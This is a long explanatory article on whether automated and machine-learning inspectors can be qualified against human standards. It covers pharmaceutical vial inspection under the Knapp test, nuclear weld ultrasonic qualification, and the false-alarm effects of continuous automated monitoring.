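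According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* (2026), EMA has publicly reopened a different part of the draft, on whether critical work should exclude generative AI and other models that can give different outputs for the same input. If EMA allows these models, companies will need to run each one repeatedly to find out how often it catches a given defect, much as they already do with human inspectors.

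The agency is also preparing guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. It has named a report by CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, as an important foundation for that guidance. Public consultation is not due until the second quarter of 2027, so it is too early to say whether regulators will ask AI to match human performance there too.

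### The Knapp test

Drug makers usually test for parity with a procedure that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma, a drug company, applied it to a new inspection machine at its site in Vernouillet, France:

1. The company assembled a test kit in which 10 per cent of the containers held a known particle and the rest were good. The particles included glass, stainless steel, plastics, fibres and fragments of piston seal, in several sizes.
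2. Five qualified inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts on every container.
3. For each container, the company calculated the detection probability, which is the share of the 50 inspections that ended in rejection.
4. It sorted the containers into an accept zone (below 30 per cent), a grey zone (from 30 to just under 70 per cent) and a reject zone (70 per cent or more).
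5. It averaged the detection probabilities of the reject-zone containers. This average is the manual reject zone efficiency.
6. The machine inspected the kit 50 times. Its average detection probability for those same reject-zone containers is the automated reject zone efficiency.
7. The machine passes if its average is at least as high as the human one.

In symbols, let hᵢ be the detection probability of container i when people inspect it, and aᵢ the probability when the machine does. The machine passes if

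average of aᵢ ≥ average of hᵢ, taken over the containers with hᵢ ≥ 0.7.

The human inspectors therefore set the score that the machine must reach and also decide which containers count. In effect, the reference standard is whether people usually notice a defect, not whether the container has one. This makes some sense, because Posset and colleagues define a visible particle as one that people can detect at least 70 per cent of the time. In a clear solution, that usually means a particle at least 150 micrometres across.

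But a particle that inspectors catch 60 per cent of the time falls in the grey zone, which the comparison leaves out. A machine could miss it on every run and still pass, although inspectors would have stopped six in ten such vials from reaching patients. Matching inspectors only in the reject zone therefore does not preserve all the protection they gave.

The result also depends on who the inspectors are. A machine with an average detection rate of 80 per cent passes at a factory whose inspectors average 75 per cent and fails at one whose inspectors average 90. Weaker inspectors can also reduce the number of particles the machine has to find, because a difficult particle that they catch only 65 per cent of the time falls outside the reject zone. Posset and colleagues ask for a representative group of qualified inspectors, which discourages a company from picking its worst, but inspectors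 at two factories can still differ in skill.

The test may, on the other hand, overstate how well people inspect at work. In the kit, one container in ten is defective. The guide's typical limits for investigating a production batch are 0.5 to 1 per cent for a critical defect and 1 to 3 per cent for a major one, so any one kind of defect is normally rarer than that on the line. If vial inspectors miss more when targets are rarer, as the volunteers in the search experiments did, a machine that matches their test results would catch a larger share of defects on the line than they do.

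Chance at the 70 per cent boundary has a similar but smaller effect. A container with a true detection probability of 68 per cent may score 72 per cent in 50 inspections and enter the reject zone, while one with a true probability of 72 per cent may score 68 per cent and fall outside it. This makes the human average that the machine has to beat slightly too high.

### What an average can conceal

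Suppose the reject zone has four containers, each with a different particle:

| Container | People reject it | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 82.5% | 85% |

The machine misses container D 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as people do. It still passes because its perfect results on the other three containers raise its average.

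Whether the machine lets more defective vials reach patients than people do depends on how common each defect is in production. If all four are equally common, people miss 175 of every 1,000 defective vials and the machine misses 150. But if defect D accounts for 70 per cent of defects and the others for 10 per cent each, people miss 250 and the machine misses 420. The machine misses more than people do once D makes up more than about 31 per cent of defects.

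The Knapp average reflects these proportions only if the kit happens to match them. Companies instead build kits to cover the range of known defects, and a kit with as many rare defects as common ones gives both the same weight. The average also ignores severity. Posset and colleagues distinguish critical defects, which may harm patients or compromise sterility, from major ones, which may alter the product's content or function. If D were a critical defect and A, B and C were not, few people would consider the trade an improvement.

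A machine's misses may also be harder to correct later. Posset and colleagues warn that an automated system that misses certain defects on its first run is likely to miss them again on a second. If two people inspected container D and their errors were independent, both would miss it 9 per cent of the time. The machine would miss it on both of two runs 36 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, and more often if the same weakness caused both misses.

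### Comparing by defect category

The ECA guide partly fixes this by telling companies to run the kit through the machine at least ten times and to compare detection rates by defect category, though not container by container.

If containers A to D represent four categories, such as glass, steel, plastic and fibre, the machine fails on the fourth, where it scores 40 per cent against the inspectors' 70. If the company puts them all in one category called "particles", the averages are the same as before and the machine passes. The guide lets the company define the categories.

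Even a category that looks narrow can cover very different tasks. LEO Pharma's kit had piston seal particles from 50 to 1,000 micrometres. If the company treated these as one category, a machine that always caught the large ones could miss many of the small ones and still match the human inspectors' average.

Narrower categories need more testing. Knapp and a colleague, Lee Abramson, published tables that show how many runs a company needs for 95 per cent confidence in the comparison. If people and the machine both average 88 per cent, the tables give a constant of 914. The company divides this by the number of containers in the reject zone, so it needs 12 runs with 80 containers in the zone and 31 runs with 30.

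If the company splits the 80 defective containers into eight categories of ten and wants the same confidence in each, it needs 92 runs rather than 12, assuming both sides still average 88 per cent in every category. The kit must have about 800 containers to keep the defective ones at 10 per cent. Posset and colleagues recommend about ten seconds for a person to inspect each container, so one run takes about 2.2 hours. Twelve runs take 27 hours and 92 take more than 200. At the guide's goal of no more than four hours of inspection a day, one inspector would need about seven days for 12 runs and 51 days for 92.

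Some companies will not have enough defective containers. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), writing about automated inspection of high-risk medical devices, note that it is difficult in practice to reach statistical significance with limited defect data. Repeated runs help only partly, because 92 runs with the same ten vials show how well the machine finds those ten particles but give less evidence of how well it will find the next particle of the same kind.

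Under the plain Knapp rule, a machine exactly as good as people has roughly an even chance of scoring at least as high as they do in any one category. If the company applied the rule separately to eight categories, such a machine would have about a 1 in 256 chance of passing them all.

Posset and colleagues instead ask for "statistically equivalent" results but set no margin. A company might take that to mean no statistically significant difference, which is easy to achieve with few samples. For example, if a category has three containers, and people and the machine each inspect each container ten times, people could catch 24 out of 30 and the machine only 18, and a standard test would not count the difference as significant. The company can avoid this by naming in advance the largest shortfall it will accept, then showing that the machine's shortfall is smaller.

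Checks on the production line may not reveal the weak category either. The guide suggests, for example, that people re-inspect 5,000 containers that the machine has already inspected. Suppose defect D occurs in one vial in 2,000. A machine that misses 60 per cent of these vials would leave an average of 1.5 among the 5,000, and inspectors who catch 70 per cent of those would find about one. If the machine missed only 30 per cent, they would find about half as many. They would find nothing 35 per cent of the time with the worse machine and 59 per cent of the time with the better one, so a clean result is weak evidence of which machine the company has.

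The guide also tells companies to run a smaller kit through the machine before and after each batch. That kit may contain only the more obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers. It can show that a camera has failed, but a machine that is poor at detecting small fibres would still pass.

Comparing the classifier with human inspectors on each category of defect prevents a good average from hiding poor results, provided that the categories are narrow, each has plenty of samples, and the company has decided how large a shortfall it will accept. Rare and dangerous defects are the least likely to have enough samples.

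### Good vials in the reject bin

Machines also reject good containers, and manufacturers call this false alarm rate the false reject rate. Air bubbles often cause false rejects because camera systems cannot distinguish them from particles. According to *Automated Visual Inspection*, a 2025 article on a website for manufacturing-quality specialists, machines also reject containers because of particles too small for people to see.

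The Knapp pass rule does not count these errors because it uses only containers from the reject zone, so a machine that rejected every container would score 100 per cent and pass.

False rejects can even raise the machine's score. Suppose that it detects the particle in a defective container with probability p and, independently, rejects any container because of a bubble with probability f. The test then records a detection probability of

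p + (1 − p) × f.

If p is 79 per cent and f is 20 per cent, the recorded figure is 83.2 per cent. The machine is worse than people at finding particles, but its recorded figure is above the human average of 82.5 per cent because it mistakes bubbles for particles.

LEO Pharma guarded against this. Its product can contain harmless bubbles, so staff checked the saved images to confirm that the machine had reacted to the particle. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences, so the company looked for a way to justify fewer runs. Checking the images was laborious, but without it the company could not have told how much of the machine's score came from bubbles.

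A kit that includes good containers at least lets the company count false rejects. Posset and colleagues, however, allow companies to leave the good containers out when they test a machine against preset detection rates, on the grounds that machines do not suffer from operator bias or fatigue. A kit without good containers cannot give a false alarm rate, because only a good container can be falsely rejected. Their reason would be fair if the good containers were there only to control for bias and fatigue in human inspectors.

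The guide suggests that inspectors should wrongly reject no more than a set share of good samples, "e.g. 5-10%", in their first qualification test. It gives no equivalent figure for machines, and neither does *Automated Visual Inspection*. The article reports that the rules for medicines manufacturing do not require a limit on a machine's false rejects, though it advises companies to set one.

Suppose a machine on a production line matches the human false reject rate of 5 per cent. In a batch of 100,000 vials, 1,000 of them defective, it would discard 4,950 good ones. If it catches 85 per cent of the defective vials, only about one in seven rejected vials is defective.

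The article gives two views of how much this matters. Rejecting a good vial does not endanger a patient, so a manufacturer may choose to bear the cost. But officials could object that a machine that makes systematic errors has not been properly qualified.

The first view is right about a single vial. Across a whole batch, though, rejecting good vials is wasteful, so manufacturers have a reason to recover them, and some have people reinspect the rejects. If the machine catches 85 per cent of defective vials and a person then catches 82.5 per cent of the defective vials among its rejects, the two together catch about 70 per cent (assuming independent errors), which is worse than either alone. The article warns of this and adds that the US Food and Drug Administration could regard the practice as "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until the product passes.

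Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting rejected containers but make an exception for unclear results. The machine can send a doubtful container to a separate "grey channel", where it rests until any bubbles have gone before the manufacturer inspects it again. This lets the manufacturer keep a low cut-off without rejecting as many good vials. The draft Annex 22 has a similar provision for an "undecided" outcome when a model's confidence is very low.

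The manufacturer can instead raise the machine's cut-off. *Automated Visual Inspection* recommends setting the machine not to reject containers whose particles are invisible to people. Human performance then becomes the maximum as well as the minimum, because the company reduces a more sensitive machine's sensitivity to roughly that of a person. This avoids throwing away medicines that human inspectors would have passed. But the visible limit is based on what people can practicably inspect, so matching it does not show that particles below it are harmless.

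### Does machine learning need a new test?

Older inspection machines follow rules that engineers write, while newer ones learn from images of good and defective containers. Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*, argue that companies can adopt the newer machines without changing how they qualify inspection machines. A company would freeze the trained model, so that it no longer learns, and put it through the existing tests. Veillon and colleagues also report that, in studies, machine learning detected defects better and rejected fewer good containers than conventional inspection software.

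The existing procedure does still work in a mechanical sense. The Knapp test records only which containers a machine rejects, so a company can run it on any frozen model. In principle, the averaging problem and the uncounted false rejects are no worse for a learned model than for an older machine, and if machine learning does reduce false rejects, it eases the second problem. But improving on conventional software does not show that a model matches human inspectors, and both problems remain if the tests stay unchanged.

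A learned model can also fail in ways that are harder to foresee than the failures of a hand-written rule. An engineer who writes a rule about size and contrast has some idea which particles it will miss, but a learned model may rely on features that nobody chose and that may be absent at another site or on another production line.

In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a case from his own consulting work. A drug company used an AI tool to classify reports of manufacturing problems by risk. The tool had been trained on reports from a site that made sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site too. The packaging reports lacked the words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", so it rated every problem as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each rating because each looked plausible. Bhandari and the company noticed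 the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

This is one consultant's account, and the tool read text rather than images of vials. But a vial classifier could fail similarly if the company trained it on one production line and used it on another with different glass or lighting. A kit assembled on the first line would not reveal the problem. To address this, the draft Annex 22 lists site and equipment among the possible subgroups and requires companies to monitor whether the items a model receives still resemble those it was tested on.

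The draft would also add requirements to the existing qualification process that Veillon and colleagues had not seen when they wrote two years earlier. Companies would have to record which features of an image led to each decision in the test, and review whether those features made sense. They would also have to keep the containers for the final test separate from those used in training, unless the relevant features are independent.

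That last requirement is hardest to meet for rare defects. A model that has already learned from the vials in the kit may do well on them and badly on new ones, so the company needs one set of defective vials for training and another for testing. For common defects, it can collect more vials. A defect that turns up a few times a year may not supply enough for both sets, and the draft discourages artificially generated test data, which would be the easiest way to make up the shortage. The company may then have to choose between using its few examples to train the model and using them to test it.

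## Do qualification tests written for human inspectors measure an automated one?

Nuclear plants are short of test items too. Testing a weld inspector requires building a full-size section of pipe with realistic cracks in it. Meyer and Holmes (2022) point out in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* that such blocks are expensive even compared with those in other industries. The American test for inspectors therefore uses few flaws and relies on candidates' earlier training for the rest of the evidence that they are competent. A classifier doesn't have that training, so a pass is weaker evidence that it will do well on the next weld.

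### How a person qualifies

Inspectors look for cracks by sending ultrasound into the metal and studying the echoes. A crack reflects sound, but so can the shape of the weld or the structure of the metal. Until the late 1980s, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code specified in detail how to calibrate the equipment, how to scan, and which echoes to record.

That approach failed, according to *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, a 2013 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors missed large leaking cracks. In trials, methods based on echo strength were unreliable because many flaws reflected sound quite differently from the machined notches used for calibration. Teams given a better written procedure and training in it hardly improved in blind tests.

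ASME then replaced much of the detail with a performance criterion. Appendix VIII, published in 1989, lets inspectors choose their method but requires the procedure, the equipment and the people to pass a test on specimens with known flaws. The specimens consist of grading units, lengths of weld with or without a flaw. The examiners hide the inside surface and the specimen's identity from the candidate, who must say where the flaws are.

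The pass marks below are for welds that join two different metals. They come from *Request for Alternative to ASME Section XI, Appendix VIII, Supplement 10* (Weinkam, 2003), which asked the NRC to let several plants use a revised table.

| Flawed units | Detections needed | Unflawed units | False calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| 15 | 11 | 23 | 3 |
| 20 | 14 | 30 | 5 |

The code's "probability of detection" is what earlier sections called sensitivity. Its "false call probability" is the false alarm rate, with unflawed grading units as the denominator.

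The old rule required twice as many unflawed units as flawed ones. Weinkam proposed one and a half times as many, partly because that was a more reasonable number for a person to examine. That reason doesn't apply to a classifier, which does not tire. An examiner could test the classifier on hundreds of unflawed units and measure its false alarm rate far more precisely.

### Ninety per cent detection, with 95 per cent confidence

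Engineers usually draw the probability of detection as a curve that rises with flaw depth. Inspections are commonly required to find at least 90 per cent of flaws of a given size, with 95 per cent confidence. NASA, for example, has a method for estimating the flaw size at which an individual inspector reaches this "90/95" level.

The smallest test that can establish it has 29 flaws, and the inspector must find them all. An inspector who finds exactly 90 per cent of flaws has a probability of 0.9 to the power 29, or 0.047, of doing so. A perfect result would therefore be unusual for anyone at or below 90 per cent. With 28 flaws the probability is 0.052, just too high. In general, for a required detection probability p and confidence C, a test without misses needs

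n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p).

With no misses, a test needs 59 flaws to show 95 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to show 99 per cent detection. For 90 per cent detection, one miss raises the number needed from 29 to 46, and three misses raise it to 76. The formula also assumes that each flaw is a separate trial and that the test flaws resemble those in the plant.

Appendix VIII does not hold individual inspectors to this standard. The table shows how often inspectors of different skill would pass the detection part of each test.

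| Flaws the inspector really finds | Passes 8 of 10 | Passes 14 of 20 | Passes 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 5% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | 23% |

More than three-quarters of inspectors who find 95 per cent of flaws would fail a test that requires them to find 29 out of 29, and ASME's working group considered tests with tight confidence limits too expensive. Good inspectors rarely fail the shorter tests, but a score of 8 out of 10 by itself shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true detection rate is at least about 49 per cent.

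The drafters accepted this because they saw the test as a screen. NRC explains that candidates were supposed to already have formal training and long practice, which a separate appendix covers, so the test only had to confirm that they had acquired the skill. The report warns that changing either appendix could undermine the assumptions behind both.

The test for the procedure itself is much harder, because the procedure must lead to the detection of every flaw in a blind set, typically 30 or more and sometimes close to 100. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which runs the American qualification programme and is also helping to develop classifiers for weld inspection, suggested in 2022 that a classifier would probably count as part of the procedure. If so, it would have to flag every flaw in the set.

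### Grading a commercial system

In 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested Box, a commercial classifier from the Finnish company Trueflaw, for the NRC (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*). They ran it on ultrasonic recordings of mock-up welds between different metals. Most of the flaws were cracks grown by repeated heating and cooling. The researchers had recorded the data in the same way as Box's training data, which should have made the task easier.

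The version they received in April found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies there were 40 in total. The 95 per cent bounds ran from 81 to 99 per cent, so the result does not establish that the system detects at least 90 per cent of flaws. A person whose true detection rate was 92.5 per cent would pass a test that requires finding 8 of 10 flaws about 97 per cent of the time. The system would have failed if it had been tested as a procedure that has to find every flaw.

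Elen and colleagues also report a false call probability of 44 per cent and a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.44. They give no denominator for the false call probability, so it is hard to compare with the limit in the human test. If it means that 44 per cent of unflawed grading units drew a false call, the system would have about a 1 per cent chance of making no more than two false calls in 15 units.

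Part of the difficulty is that the classifier's output differs in form from a human candidate's answers. A candidate says whether each stretch of weld has a flaw. The classifier lists suspicious places, or indications, and a single crack can appear on the list several times because sound reflects from its tip as well as its base. In one example, the system produced six indications for two flaws. The researchers had to write new grading rules, which counted the first indication of a flaw as a detection and discarded repeats and any indication of zero size. Under these rules, the six indications became two detections and four rejects. A stricter grader could have counted the repeats as false calls, since each takes an analyst's time.

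The researchers also did not count true negatives, the unflawed places that the system correctly left alone. They considered true negatives inapplicable to software that marks locations, but nobody can calculate specificity without counting them. Meyer and Holmes describe a remedy from an earlier international study, in which researchers divided the unflawed material into blank grading units and counted how many contained a false call. The false alarm rate then depends on the length of the units. Four well-separated false calls in two metres of sound weld give a rate of 10 per cent with 50-millimetre units and 20 per cent with 100-millimetre ones. An organisation that wants to compare a classifier with people has to fix the length first and use it for both.

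A second version of the system, which arrived that summer, found every flaw. Elen confirms in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it also made more false calls. The vendor may have trained a better model or just lowered the cut-off on the old one. To tell which, we would need a false alarm rate with a clear denominator for each version, and the published results don't include one.

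### What a pass takes for granted

A short test can work well when most candidates are competent. Suppose nine in ten candidates find 95 per cent of flaws and the tenth finds half. If passing requires finding at least 8 of 10 flaws, only about one pass in 160 goes to a poor inspector. If only one candidate in ten were good, a third of the passes would go to poor ones. Training and experience make human candidates more like the mostly competent group, but nobody knows in advance which group a new classifier resembles.

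A test that requires finding all 30 flaws largely solves this problem, since a classifier that finds half of all flaws has almost no chance of passing. But it still shows only how well the classifier does on specimens like those in the test. A person who has learned what a crack echo looks like can usually recognise one in a slightly different weld. Appendix VIII requires specimens from the largest and smallest pipes that the procedure covers, but within that range it relies on the inspector to handle what the specimens leave out.

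Elen and colleagues present a second experiment that shows how badly misplaced this trust can be with a model. The researchers trained a research network, not the commercial system, on data from a flat stainless steel plate with four saw cuts and then tested it on a section of stainless steel pipe with three heat-grown cracks. The network flagged none of the 128 flawed cases in the test data, but its accuracy was still 73 per cent because it raised no false alarms in the 352 unflawed cases.

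The difference in appearance between cracks and saw cuts, which would repeat the old problem with machined notches, may be only part of the explanation. A network trained on the same plate flagged 262 of 270 flawed cases from another pipe section, with no false alarms, and that section had three cracks as well as four saw cuts. So the type of flaw probably matters less than some other difference between the specimens, or matters only in combination with one. An examiner who happened to use the second pipe section would have passed a network that missed every crack in the first.

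Also, the 128 cases came from only three cracks, and the 270 came from only seven flaws. As with repeated runs of the same vials, repeated recordings of one crack do not count as separate flaws in the 90/95 formula.

### When the test specimens come round again

Examiners try to stop people from learning the test. Weinkam asked for permission not to tell candidates which region held a flaw they had to measure, to protect the specimens. Weinkam also asked for a less predictable mix of flaw depths to discourage "testmanship".

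A developer who never sees the specimens can still get a model through a test by submitting one version after another. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of flaws. It has a 4 per cent chance of finding all 30 in a procedure test. If the developer submits 20 versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58 per cent, even though none is better than the first. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers that chance. The chance rises if the developer finds out which flaws the last version missed and can correct for them.

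Researchers at PNNL ran both versions of Box on the same recordings. Nothing suggests that the vendor tuned the second version to those recordings, but its perfect score would be stronger evidence if it came from flaws that no earlier version had been tested on.

EPRI came across a related problem in a 2022 trial at an American plant, where a classifier was screening data from the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The classifier kept flagging a harmless feature at the end of the tubes, so the team retrained it on site with three files from the previous inspection. The share of data flagged fell from about 5 to 2 per cent, and a check against benchmark data showed no loss of detection. But EPRI expects a qualified model to stay frozen, so a plant that retrains its model this way would lose the qualification. And if developers check each retrained model against the same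 benchmark, they gradually turn the benchmark into training data.

The solution is to use more flaws, and digital ones are cheap to make. Researchers can alter the recording of a real flaw to create "virtual" flaws of other sizes and positions. EPRI used virtual flaws to train its model on cracks that run around a tube, because the real training data contained only cracks that run along it. Virtual flaws are less convincing in a test, because a model could pass by recognising traces of the editing if the same technique produced both the training flaws and the test flaws.

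### The human test is uneven too

These objections to classifiers would carry little weight if people passed the tests easily and then inspected reliably, but many do not pass. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) gives an average pass rate of 57 per cent for certified ultrasonic examiners who had passed before and were requalifying to find one kind of stress corrosion crack. Experienced candidates rarely had a pass rate above 50 per cent on their first attempt at tests that simulate field inspections.

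Low pass rates can mean that the test works. An EPRI analysis of results for reactor vessels found very good detection and credited the programme with screening out weaker candidates. But candidates also retake the test, and each attempt gives a poor inspector another chance to pass by luck. Someone who finds half of all flaws has a 5 per cent chance of passing an 8-of-10 test on a single attempt and about a 16 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. In 2008, NRC staff also doubted whether examiners kept their skill for the three years between tests.

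Inspectors have since missed cracks in working plants. The NRC cites the North Anna plant, where an inspection missed cracking in a weld and workers found five cracks while preparing to repair it.

A classifier did better on data from another American plant, where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged cracks in several successive examinations. When EPRI ran its classifier on the old recordings, it flagged every flawed region each time, along with enough other data to make up 13 per cent of the total. Most of the recordings came from an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data, so the classifier worked on some unfamiliar material. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because EPRI chose a case where people were known to have failed. An analyst would also still have had to recognise the cracks in the flagged data, and some of the original inspectors had seen the signals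 and misread them.

*Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (2025), a conference paper, makes a broader but more modest claim, that machine learning could reach levels "comparable" to those of skilled operators. The paper is about how to train a model that still works on a different dataset, which suggests that researchers in the field do not consider that problem solved.

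### What European guidance adds

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group of nuclear operators and inspection specialists, has adapted its own test for people to classifiers. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, keeps most of the existing process and asks for several additions:

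- The developer freezes the model before qualification and keeps a record of its version.
- The data for training, for checks during development and for final qualification are independent of one another.
- A written justification describes the training data and gives evidence that the model has not merely memorised it. The justification also estimates how much the model's performance would vary with different training data.
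- One blind trial replaces the usual pair, in which an open trial tests the procedure and a blind one tests the operator.
- The hardest test flaws include those that are hard for the model, such as types that were rare in its training data. Human trials concentrate on flaws that are physically hard to detect.

The last addition deals most directly with the network that missed all the cracks in the pipe. An examiner who knew the network had learned only from saw cuts would put cracks in the test. To know that, the examiner would need an honest and detailed account of the training data, which a vendor may prefer not to share.

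ENIQ also recommends watching the false alarm rate as an early warning. Sound metal is far more common than flawed metal, so a model's errors on unfamiliar data should appear first as extra false alarms. EPRI's results fit this expectation, as the flag rate rose to 13 per cent on the unfamiliar set-up while detection held up. The research network's results do not, because it raised no false alarms while missing every flaw. A low false alarm rate therefore does not prove that the model is still finding cracks, though a rising one is a good reason to investigate.

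According to ENIQ, a classifier needs qualification even if an analyst also reviews all the data, because its flags may influence the analyst. If the analyst looks only at what the classifier flags, the classifier takes over responsibility for everything else.

### Ringhals, and the position in 2026

In 2025, Ringhals in Sweden became the first nuclear plant to use such a system with regulatory approval. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reports that Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system and that the Swedish Qualification Centre approved it for inspecting the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel lid. Ringhals had no suitable specimens of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the United States.

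EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the test. The classifier first had to flag every flaw in the blind specimens. After it did, the analysts took their part with access to all the data, and everyone who took it passed. During the first inspection at the plant, the analysts checked all the data themselves because they did not trust the classifier. After several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and the plant relied on it from the start of the next inspection.

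Those few days added little evidence, so the case for trusting the classifier rests almost entirely on the blind test. According to EPRI, suspicious signals take up about a quarter of an inch in four miles of data, which gave the classifier few chances to miss one.

The two-stage test that EPRI outlined in 2022 has no limit on false alarms in its first stage, so a classifier that flagged everything would pass that stage, just as a machine that rejected every vial would pass the Knapp test. In EPRI's mock qualification, the classifier flagged every flawed region, but it flagged between 13 and 59 per cent of the data, compared with 2 per cent in the field trial. EPRI attributes the difference to the specimens, which contain far more flaws than a working reactor.

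The analyst therefore practises on flags that are often real, then goes to a plant where nearly all of them are harmless. In the field trial, more than half of the flags came from the edge of the weld or from mechanical marks. Like the volunteers who searched for rare targets, an analyst who has dismissed a long run of harmless flags may become reluctant to report a crack, and neither stage of the test would reveal this.

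EPRI Journal reports that regulators support tools that keep an analyst involved, and that fully automated analysis would need substantial further evidence and rule changes. This is EPRI's account of the regulators' view, and EPRI itself is not asking for inspections without people. The NRC (2026) put AI-assisted inspection on the agenda of its annual technical meeting with the industry in January, and its staff gave their own talk on how to introduce machine learning. PNNL plans to retrain the weld model to find out whether each site needs its own requirements. If so, one national set of specimens will not be enough to qualify a classifier for every plant.

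## What happens to alarm limits when every item is checked automatically?

A qualification test measures how well a reviewer judges individual items. The number of alarms a limit produces also depends on how many judgements the reviewer makes, and automation usually increases that number. A program can check a patient every minute, and it can check every patient or online post instead of only those that worried somebody. Checking more often and checking more items both produce more false alarms, even if each judgement is as good as a person's.

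### Checking more often

Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a stable patient. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each check on a stable patient has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a patient whom a nurse checks six times a day has a 5.9 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that day. With a monitor that checks every half hour, or 48 times a day, the chance is 38 per cent. On a ward with 30 stable patients, the average number of false alarms rises from about 2 a day to about 14.

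The monitor's false alarm rate per check would have to fall to about 0.13 per cent to keep the daily chance of a false alarm at 5.9 per cent. In the bell-curve model, that means raising the cut-off by about 0.7 standard deviations, so each check would miss more deteriorating patients. The monitor can catch some of them at its next check, half an hour later.

In practice, successive readings resemble each other. A patient with a naturally fast pulse at ten o'clock probably still has one at half past, and a loose sensor stays loose. Suppose that 1 per cent of readings are still false, but that a false reading lasts for four checks on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in 48 checks then drops from 38 to about 12 per cent. If a patient's readings never changed during the day, the chance would be 1 per cent.

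However, the total number of false readings stays the same. They are concentrated in fewer patients, so a monitor that sounds at every high reading will repeatedly call the nurse back to the same bed. Correlation also reduces the benefit of checking more often, as it does when the same machine inspects a vial twice.

### Checking everything

People often review only what somebody has reported or found suspicious. For example, a website might have a million posts, 1,000 of which break its rules. Users report 1,000 posts, and 200 of those break the rules. A reviewer flags 90 per cent of the posts that break the rules and 5 per cent of those that don't.

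| | Rule-breaking posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported posts only | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| All posts | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

With the same error rates, a classifier finds five times as many rule-breaking posts when it checks every post as when it checks only reported ones. But nearly all its flags are wrong, because only 0.1 per cent of all posts break the rules, compared with 20 per cent of reported posts. To keep 82 per cent of flags correct, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02 per cent. The example is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to report harmless posts that look bad, so the harmless posts nobody reported should be easier to clear.

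Hospital nurses check the sickest patients most often. A ward might have 20 patients with an early warning score of 0, eight with scores from 1 to 4, and two with scores of 5 or 6. If nurses follow the minimum timetable and check the middle group every six hours, they make 120 checks a day, and 48 of those (40 per cent) are on the two sickest patients. A monitor that checks everyone equally often takes only 7 per cent of its readings from those two, so a smaller share of its readings comes from patients who are likely to need help.

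### A score designed for the nurse's round

NEWS2, the 2017 version of the early warning score, has limits of 5 and 7. It is based on an earlier score that researchers derived from nearly 200,000 sets of vital signs and judged by how well a single set predicted death within 24 hours. Experts then decided what response each total should bring. A total of 5 is therefore informative about a patient's risk when it comes from one planned set of observations, but much less informative when the score reached 5 at some point in 1,440 readings.

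More readings also give more chances to set off another trigger. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent ward review if any single vital sign scores 3, whatever the total score.

Some hospital staff worried about the number of alerts even when nurses took all the readings. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* notes that NHS England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, despite limited evidence that responding to such scores saves lives and little information about the staff needed to respond. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, hospitals may let senior ward nurses stand down an alert, such as when the patient already has a treatment plan. A program that sends every score of 5 straight to a doctor gives nurses no chance to do this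 first.

### The same limits on wearable sensors

Wearable sensors can change the readings as well as how often they arrive. In *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*, Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025) put sensors on 48 patients with Covid-19 at Manchester Royal Infirmary and compared the results with nurses' readings from the same times. They could calculate 613 pairs of partial NEWS2 scores from pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen. The median score was 1 from the nurses' readings and 4 from the sensors'.

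The nurses' readings reached the limit of 5 in 43 pairs, and the sensors' readings reached it in 262. Judged by the nurses' readings, 225 of the sensors' 262 alerts were false, as were 82 of their 92 alerts at a limit of 7. The false alarm rate at a limit of 5 was 39 per cent per check, compared with 1 per cent in the worked example.

Each sensor score was paired with one nurse's score, so extra checks cannot explain this gap. Much of the problem was a shift in the scores, as with the mammogram classifier in Grampian. On the ward, the armpit sensor read on average 1.1°C lower than the nurses' ear thermometer, and the finger sensor's oxygen readings were nearly three percentage points lower. Movement can lower oxygen readings, and *Factors to Consider in the Use of Vital Signs Wearables* points out that the traditional limits were meant for patients at rest. The nurses may also account for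 some of the disagreement, since Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that staff can measure poorly and that observing a patient may alter the result.

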